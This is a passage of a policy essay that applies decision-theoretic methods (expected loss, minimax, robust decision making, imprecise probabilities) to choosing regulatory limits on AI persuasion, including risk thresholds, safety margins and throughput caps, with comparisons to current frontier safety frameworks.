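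His approach uses nested ranges of probability. People can be more confident that a wide range contains the right probability than that a narrow one does. They can rely on a narrow range held with low confidence when little is at stake, but they need more confidence, and therefore a wider range, as the stakes rise. They then apply a decision rule that works with a range of probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst expected loss across the range is smallest.

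The regulator's ranges might look like this:

| Stakes | Range for "spreading" | Worst expected loss: no limit | Conditional limit | Strict cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 0.03–0.08 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 25.0 |
| Medium | 0.02–0.40 | 40.0 | 19.6 | 25.0 |
| High | 0.005–0.60 | 60.0 | 26.4 | 25.0 |

She would set no limit at low stakes, the conditional limit at medium stakes and the strict cap at high stakes. The lone adviser's hunch of 0.40 would then affect her choice only at medium or high stakes.

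Poorly supported probabilities therefore have the most influence on the most important decisions. That makes sense for the nuclear plant, since people want engineers to consider even doubtful ways it could fail. It is less convincing for the strict cap, which loses 25 units whatever happens. At high stakes the regulator would accept that certain loss because the conditional limit's worst expected loss is 1.4 units higher, even though that worst case assumes a probability that few of her advisers may believe. She could use E-admissibility instead, but with a probability range of 0.005 to 0.60 it permits all three options.

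Bradley and colleagues also leave the decision-maker to judge how high the stakes are and how much confidence they require, so a minister who already wants a cap could get one by calling the decision high-stakes. But her advisers have less to specify than under smooth ambiguity aversion, because they only have to rank the ranges by confidence, without saying how much more confident they are in one than in another.

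Scientific reports may not provide even that. The IPCC had medium confidence that doubling carbon dioxide was very unlikely to warm the planet by more than 6°C, meaning a probability of 10 per cent at most. It didn't give an upper limit on that probability that scientists could state with high confidence, so readers who wanted to use nested ranges would have to supply one themselves. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply a related proposal coherently and that adopting it could mislead people. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend that proposal, which they designed to make the IPCC's findings more consistent and easier to use in decisions. A regulator commissioning new advice on persuasion could avoid this problem by asking each adviser for separate probability ranges at low, medium and high confidence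 before anyone decides how high the stakes are.

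## What each view implies for a limit on AI persuasion

The methods for choosing under uncertainty lead the regulator to different options, and each needs different information from her first.

| Method | What the regulator supplies | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | One credence in "spreading" | No limit below 0.091, strict cap above 0.559, conditional limit in between |
| Minimax loss | Only the losses | Strict cap |
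| Minimax regret | Only the losses | Conditional limit |
| Satisficing | A ceiling of 45 units on loss | Conditional limit or strict cap |
| Robust decision making | Ranges for each link, and signposts | Conditional limit that she can tighten |
| Worst expected loss | A range of 0.02 to 0.40 | Conditional limit |
| E-admissibility, maximality | The same range | No limit or conditional limit |
| Evidence triplet | The share of ignorance to assign to "spreading" | No limit below 19%, conditional limit above |
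| Smooth ambiguity aversion | Weights on 0.01 and 0.13, and a dislike of uncertainty | Conditional limit |
| Confidence approach | Nested ranges, and how high the stakes are | No limit, conditional limit or strict cap as the stakes rise |

The conditional limit appears in every row except minimax loss, but this result depends on its safeguards working. If its loss in the spreading state were 80 units instead of 40, minimax regret and worst expected loss would both select the strict cap.

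The views lead to different policies for setting the condition in a conditional limit. A Bayesian would publish her credence and the risk she is willing to tolerate, use them to set a threshold, and revise the threshold as evidence arrives. An RDM analyst would set a provisional threshold and announce which observations would change it. An imprecise-probability analyst would publish the range of probabilities her advisers defend, along with the range over which the choice stays the same, which is 0.091 to 0.559 for the conditional limit.

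### From tolerable risk to a test score

The condition could be a level of risk or a level of capability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define a risk threshold as a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. They consider a risk threshold more principled than a capability threshold because it concerns harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to depend on it. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, trace the paths from a model's capabilities to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level. Companies would then base their decisions mainly on the capability threshold.

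The rough assessment of persuasion shows how well this works. Suppose the Bayesian tolerates a 5 per cent chance that a familiar chatbot that takes a side causes a lasting one-point shift. If the lasting effect grows in proportion to the laboratory effect, a model reaches that limit at these scores:

| Persuasion between people | Equal distances equally likely (points) | Equal ratios equally likely (points) |
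|---|---:|---:|
| None | 26 | 67 |
| Doubles the shift | 13 | 34 |
| Triples the shift | 9 | 22 |

Leading models scored about 12.9 points, so they exceed only the 9-point threshold. A threshold of 67 points is far above anything researchers have measured and would restrict nobody. The tolerance is 5 per cent throughout, so the thresholds differ almost entirely because of assumptions that the experiments can't yet test. Koessler and colleagues advise that risk thresholds should inform capability thresholds without determining them, which seems right for persuasion.

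An RDM analyst would ask how persuasive a model has to be before a one-point shift is possible. With every other link at its highest value, the model would have to reach 8.9 points, or 4.4 if persuasion between people doubles the shift. Random laypeople achieved 4.7, so a threshold of 4.4 could restrict a chatbot that argues no better than they do. Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds become too strict when companies consider whether a harm is possible and ignore how likely it is.

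The analyst can reduce this problem by including reach in the threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a threshold for misinformation, but leaves blank the rates of reach and engagement that would be intolerable. For a chatbot that takes a side, the analyst could set reach at 30 per cent of adults, or at 15 per cent if she expects persuasion between people to double the shift. The paper's recommended thresholds for persuasion itself cover fraud and misinformation that does severe harm immediately, so they would not catch a slow drift in opinion.

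The imprecise-probability analyst would use two thresholds. If she finds every assumption in the table defensible, a model that scores below 9 points is within the tolerance under all of them, and one that scores above 67 is within it under none. Safety regulators often use two levels of risk as well. In British nuclear regulation, a plant's yearly risk of killing any given member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A company whose risk falls between the two levels must usually keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. Today's leading models would fall between the analyst's two thresholds, so they would need safeguards but could stay on the market.

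Someone also has to choose the tolerance, and other industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people varies from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. The tolerance has to cover the combined risk from all companies. If five companies each accepted an independent 5 per cent chance of causing the shift, the chance that at least one would cause it would be 23 per cent. Comparing every model with a world without persuasive AI, instead of with rival models, would avoid what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases in risk add up unnoticed.

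### How much margin to leave

A Bayesian's calculation already includes part of her safety margin. She chooses the conditional limit even at a credence of 0.10 that the danger is large, because underestimating the danger would be much worse than overestimating it. If her staff then lowered the threshold to be safe, they would count the harm from underestimating the danger twice. She would still need an allowance for tests that understate a model's ability, unless her credence already accounts for them.

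An RDM analyst's margin depends on how fast she can respond. Suppose she expects trouble once 30 per cent of adults use a chatbot that takes a side, and the share is growing by 4 percentage points a year. If passing a new rule takes two years, she has to start when the share reaches 22 per cent. If the rule is already written and takes a month to bring into force, she can wait until the share is almost 30 per cent.

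When the imprecise-probability analyst judges options by their worst expected loss, her margin comes from the top of her range of probabilities. Its size therefore depends on her most worried adviser, whether or not that adviser has good reasons to worry.

Koessler and colleagues suggest larger margins for harms that are severe or hard to reverse. The Dutch nuclear regulator goes further and makes the permitted probability 100 times lower when an accident would kill ten times as many people. By the same rule, a regulator who tolerated a 5 per cent chance of a one-point shift in opinion would tolerate only a 0.05 per cent chance of a ten-point shift. Opinions can drift back, which is a reason for a smaller margin than for deaths. But a country can't easily rerun an election after the effect has faded, so a larger margin in the months before a vote would make sense.

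### What each side has to prove

Raman and colleagues would make developers show that their models are safe before release. They cite a survey in which 51 to 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues also prefer that regulators set them, because companies choose risks that harm the public. They add that a company facing a risk threshold has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors.

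Holding companies to their present policies would be hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these policies on 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

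A Bayesian can put a number on the burden of proof. If she starts with a credence of 0.2 and a conditional limit, a developer who wants the limit removed needs evidence more than 2.5 times as likely in the contained state as in the spreading state. A campaigner who wants the strict cap needs evidence about five times as likely in the spreading state. The conditional limit stays until one of them produces that evidence.

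If the imprecise-probability analyst changes the rule only when every credence in her set supports the change, the standards of evidence are much higher. If her credences range from 0.02 to 0.40, the developer's evidence has to be 6.7 times as likely in the contained state as in the spreading state, and the campaigner's has to be 62 times as likely in the spreading state as in the contained state. This considerably favors the rule already in force, so the choice of the first rule matters more than it does for a Bayesian.

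An RDM analyst would probably make developers supply the evidence, because they can see how many people discuss politics with their models and what the models reply. She could require them to report both, and could treat missing data as a reason to tighten the limit.

### The next study

All three analysts would want evidence from outside the laboratory. The Bayesian would fund a study that could move her credence across 0.091. The imprecise-probability analyst would want a study that could reduce the disagreement among her advisers, and the RDM analyst would want one that showed whether a safeguard works in the conditions she fears. Touzet and colleagues also call for research that links laboratory scores to real-world risk, because they regard a capability score as an input to a risk model, not its result.

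One experiment could serve all these purposes. Researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot and randomly assign them to receive one-sided or neutral replies on a policy issue over several months. Some groups would receive the one-sided replies under a safeguard. A year later, researchers could survey the participants and their friends. The study would cover repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues name as an open question, and would show whether people pass on their new opinions.

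The results could rule out a lot. Experts' median estimate for video advertisements was that 14 per cent of the laboratory effect remains in ordinary use. If the same were true of AI conversations and each person had one, each persuaded person would have to persuade 0.8 others on average for the shift to reach one point.

### When to tighten or loosen

The views differ in how quickly a result would change the rule. In the earlier field-study example, a Bayesian who starts at 0.2 would impose the strict cap after one alarm and remove the limit after one study without an alarm. An imprecise-probability analyst who waits until every credence in her range supports the same choice would need two matching studies. The Bayesian might therefore reverse the rule twice in a few years, though she can allow for this by adding a loss for each reversal.

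The RDM analyst would tighten the limit if an audit found that a widely used chatbot consistently favoured one side. She could loosen it if long follow-ups found no lasting effect, even after repeated conversations. This depends on maintaining the signposts. Mengesha warns that indicators need steady funding and skilled staff, and that without them monitoring is reduced to occasional check-ins that give no warning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also describes RDM as largely untested for this kind of AI.

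Even a somewhat arbitrary trigger can be useful if everyone knows it. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When players didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even though they all preferred to avoid the catastrophe. AI companies that are unsure how much persuasion is too much may likewise wait for one another to act.

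The conditions for loosening a limit should be as precise as those for tightening it. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. They argue that a stated risk tolerance lets outsiders see such changes by comparing each new version with the last.

### Holding AI to human length and speed

A throughput limit restricts how much a model writes and how quickly. It is a good test for these policies because researchers have measured its effect. When they gave the AI targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and was 4.2 points less persuasive than at full speed. The limit therefore makes AI roughly as persuasive as expert humans, which is slightly looser than the regulator's strict cap, under which AI would have to be less persuasive than they are.

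Taking 4.2 points from 12.9 leaves 8.7. If the lasting effect fell in the same proportion, the highest estimate for one conversation with a familiar chatbot would drop from 1.5 points to just under one. Under the assumptions that gave a 12 per cent chance of a one-point shift, that chance would fall to about 5 per cent. An RDM analyst would notice that persuasion between people could still push the total to about two points, so the limit alone wouldn't be enough.

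Whether the Bayesian would choose it depends on how much loss it causes in the contained state. Suppose it reduced the loss in the spreading state by a third, from 100 units to 67. It would be her best option at some credence only if its loss in the contained state were less than 3.3 units, about half that of the conditional limit. If that loss were 2 units, it would be best for credences between about 0.06 and 0.13. For an imprecise-probability analyst with a range of 0.02 to 0.40, it would be a third permissible option under E-admissibility.

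The loss to users could easily be larger than that. Participants rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale, and their ratings of how much they had learned fell by the same amount. They also enjoyed the conversation less. If the limit covered every use of a chatbot, someone asking for help with a tax form would wait a minute and a half for each 50 words. To avoid that, the limit would have to apply only to conversations meant to persuade, and someone would have to decide which ones those are.

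The limit's best feature is that it is easy to reverse. A company can slow down a model on its own servers, and later restore the speed, without retraining it. An RDM analyst could therefore try the limit before an election and lift it afterwards. The limit would have almost no effect on models that people can download, because whoever runs the model controls its speed. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw weights it has released.

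Evasion is a bigger problem. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the word target each day to get the right average. A company could meet a limit on average length by balancing long political arguments with short small talk, or get around a maximum by sending more messages or inviting the user back the next day. The slowed AI made about a third as many factual claims per conversation, so three slow conversations would contain about as many as one fast one. Campaign workers could also paste AI-written arguments into their own messages, which the researchers prevented in the study by disabling copy and paste.

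The limit may also be less effective against attempts to get people to act. It seems to work by reducing the number of claims an AI makes, but supplying information was the least effective of eight strategies for collecting petition signatures. Nobody has tested whether slowing an AI reduces the number of signatures or donations it gets.

A better rule would specify the result and let companies choose how to achieve it. Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measure of risk with a measure of control, so that a model that crosses a risk threshold needs safeguards that meet a control threshold. For example, if a model scores above 9 points at full speed, the public version would have to score below 9 over a series of conversations. A throughput limit would be one way to comply, as part of the conditional limit. But the tests would be expensive. Even with 1,396 slowed conversations, the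 estimated 4.2-point reduction had a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so a regulator would struggle to tell a score of 8 from a score of 9.

### Lost benefits, free expression and rivals

Limits on persuasion also affect causes that most people support. In the fundraising experiment, the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person for Save the Children than the canvassers did. With AI capped at the canvassers' level, a million such conversations would raise £147,000 less. The true loss to charity is probably smaller, because some of that money might otherwise have gone to other causes, and these participants were giving away a bonus they had just received.

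A cap on AI persuasion would burden some groups more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. The canvassers in their experiment earned £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation, which few small groups could pay. A cap would therefore protect organisations that can afford skilled people. But AI could also concentrate influence in the companies that supply it, and a cap would reduce that danger.

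Citizens might also lose information. Whether that matters depends on the quality of the information, and in the experiments some models were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less so. A throughput limit removes true claims along with false ones. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens people's reasoning. A rule that restricted only manipulation in this sense would allow honest argument, but it would also leave most of the measured persuasive effect in place.

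For free expression, the throughput limit has one advantage over rules about content, because it treats every position alike. That advantage shrinks once officials or companies have to decide which conversations count as persuasion. One reviewer might classify an argument for vaccination as health advice, and another might classify it as political persuasion. Limiting chatbots only when they take a side unasked would restrict less speech, because people could still ask for the strongest case for any view.

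These losses are hard to weigh against the harm in a common unit. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, though they would weigh benefits below that level. Koessler and colleagues would count benefits when setting the threshold itself. They describe how maritime regulators used aviation to set an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit for shipping, estimating aviation's benefits from company revenue. They doubt that this approach would suit AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. It would work even worse for political persuasion, because a campaign may pay a great deal to win votes from its rival whether or not the public gains anything.

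Rivals who ignore a limit could gain from it. Google acknowledges that some of its safeguards would do much less for society if other companies didn't adopt similar ones. Suppose two campaigns reach the same people with equally good AI, and their effects cancel. If only one obeys a throughput limit, the other gains 4.2 points per conversation. About 0.6 points of that might remain after five to ten months, if it fades as fast as the full effect did. Even if 44 per cent of adults had both conversations, the remaining gain would move the whole population by only about 0.3 points, but some elections are closer than that. The risk is smaller if the limit covers every chatbot with a large audience in the country, including foreign ones.

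### How current rules mix the views

The EU's Code of Practice contains something from each view. Its requirements to estimate probability and define acceptable risk in advance suit a Bayesian. Its safety margins make sense to someone who distrusts the estimate, and its monitoring after release resembles RDM. But the Code doesn't specify how a higher probability should change the margin, or which monitoring results should change a tier. Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow and red lines fit the imprecise-probability view quite well, because they leave a middle zone for models that are neither clearly safe nor clearly intolerable.

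OpenAI acts on cyberattack risks that it can't rule out, which is close to minimax loss. For manipulation, it prefers monitoring after release, as an RDM analyst might, but it has not published the signposts that would trigger action.

Google uses expected harm in its manipulation threshold, as a Bayesian would, but gives no probability. Its alert thresholds work more like signposts. Google may move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if Google judges that the model is still far from the manipulation threshold and that the risk remains acceptable. Moving it is sensible when the alert was too sensitive, but without a published probability or a stated condition for the move, outsiders can't tell whether Google has corrected the threshold or weakened it.
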